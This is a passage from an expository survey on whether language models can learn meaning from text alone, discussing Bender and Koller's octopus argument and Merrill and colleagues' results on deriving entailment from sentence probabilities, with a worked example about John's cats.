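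The graph results are compatible with those of Rofin and colleagues. In Othello, later moves depend on squares that don't affect the next move, so errors on later moves help the network learn those squares. In the graph task, later nodes are easy to predict without knowing the route, so errors on them don't help the network learn it. Whether next-token prediction teaches a feature therefore depends partly on whether there is an easier way to make the same predictions. How often ordinary text creates this problem is unclear. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that it affects stories that open with a conflict and explain it later, because the writer has to plan the backstory before writing the conflict, but they did not test this.

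### Can text alone teach meaning?

The theories so far assume that text contains the information a later task needs. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that text doesn't contain meaning, which they define as the relation between a piece of language and what its speaker intends to communicate. They conclude that a language model cannot learn this relation because it receives only strings. They count any system trained only to predict strings as a language model, so the argument applies to both BERT and GPT.

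Bender and Koller imagine a deep-sea octopus that taps an underwater cable and follows the messages between two people. It could learn which replies tend to follow which messages, but it has never encountered anything on land. They ask whether it could reply in place of one of the people. They make a similar argument about a system that receives the source code of many programs but never sees one run. They argue that nothing in the code shows what the instructions do.

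One reply is that programmers write tests into their code. A line such as `x = 3; assert x == 3` indicates that `x` has the value 3, because programmers mostly write tests they expect to pass. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) examined how much a system could learn from such tests by imagining a learner that is allowed to ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context.

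If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can succeed by going through all possible strings in a fixed order and representing each expression by the first string with the same value. "2+6" and "8" then get the same representation. But if values depend on context, success can be impossible. Suppose a program checks whether a number $n$ is below a secret limit. The learner tests 5, 80 and 1,000, and all are below it. The limit could still be 1,001 or infinite, and no finite number of tests can rule out every finite limit.

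This proof supports Bender and Koller, but it requires the learner to be right for every possible number, a standard that a person restricted to the same questions would also fail to meet. If $n$ can't exceed a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough. Merrill and colleagues do not claim to have proved anything about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, reached a more favourable result. They asked whether the probabilities of texts reveal entailment, which holds when one sentence can't be true unless another is. Their simplest case assumes speakers who pick at random from the sentences they believe. Then a sentence $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

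$$P(xy)=P(xx)$$

so that after saying $x$, a speaker is as likely to say $y$ as to repeat $x$.

Suppose half the speakers believe that John has one cat and half believe that he has two. The only sentences are "John has a cat" and "John has two cats", and each speaker says two sentences. Speakers who believe he has one cat can only say "John has a cat". Speakers who believe he has two choose either sentence with equal probability each time.

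| First sentence | Then "John has a cat" | Then "John has two cats" |
|---|---|---|
| John has two cats | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| John has a cat | 5/8 | 1/8 |

The first row has equal probabilities, so having two cats entails having a cat. The probabilities in the second row differ, so having a cat does not entail having two. A model could derive both facts from these probabilities alone, without sensory data about cats.

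Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. A second theorem assumes that they try to be both informative and brief. With $\$$ marking the end of a text, $x$ then entails $y$ exactly when

$$\frac{P(xy)}{P(x\,\$)}=\frac{P(yy)}{P(y\,\$)}$$

Once a speaker has said $x$, a sentence that $x$ entails adds no information, just as repeating a sentence adds none. Estimating sentence probabilities by counting takes an enormous amount of text. Merrill and colleagues calculate that it would take about 10 billion sentences for four-word sentences, roughly what GPT-3 was trained on, and 10 million times as many for ten-word sentences. A language model would therefore have to estimate the probabilities of sentences it had never seen.

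Real language models capture some of this information. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a similar test to detect entailment well above chance, though not perfectly, across many models and datasets. But the test worked in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted, and they concluded that the theory had not properly accounted for how much people repeat themselves in writing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sentence probabilities carry information about entailment, but also evidence against the original explanation of how they do so.

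Bender and Koller can accept all of this and still deny that a model learns meaning. "John has two cats" would still entail "John has a cat" if "cat" meant dog, so even perfect knowledge of entailment would not connect the word to an animal. The strongest reply is that text is more than form, because people write it to tell each other things, and their aims affect which sentences follow which. Merrill and colleagues accept that knowing how sentences relate to one another counts as knowing what they mean, at least in one sense of "meaning", while Bender and Koller require a link to what speakers intend.

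*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates the dispute to an older distinction between what an expression means in the language and what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues find no decisive reason to think that future models could never understand language, but also no assurance that they could.

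What a network learns from text could transfer to other tasks even if it included nothing that Bender and Koller would call meaning. Natural language inference, for instance, tests only how two sentences are related, and a network could learn enough about such relations from text to do well on the task.
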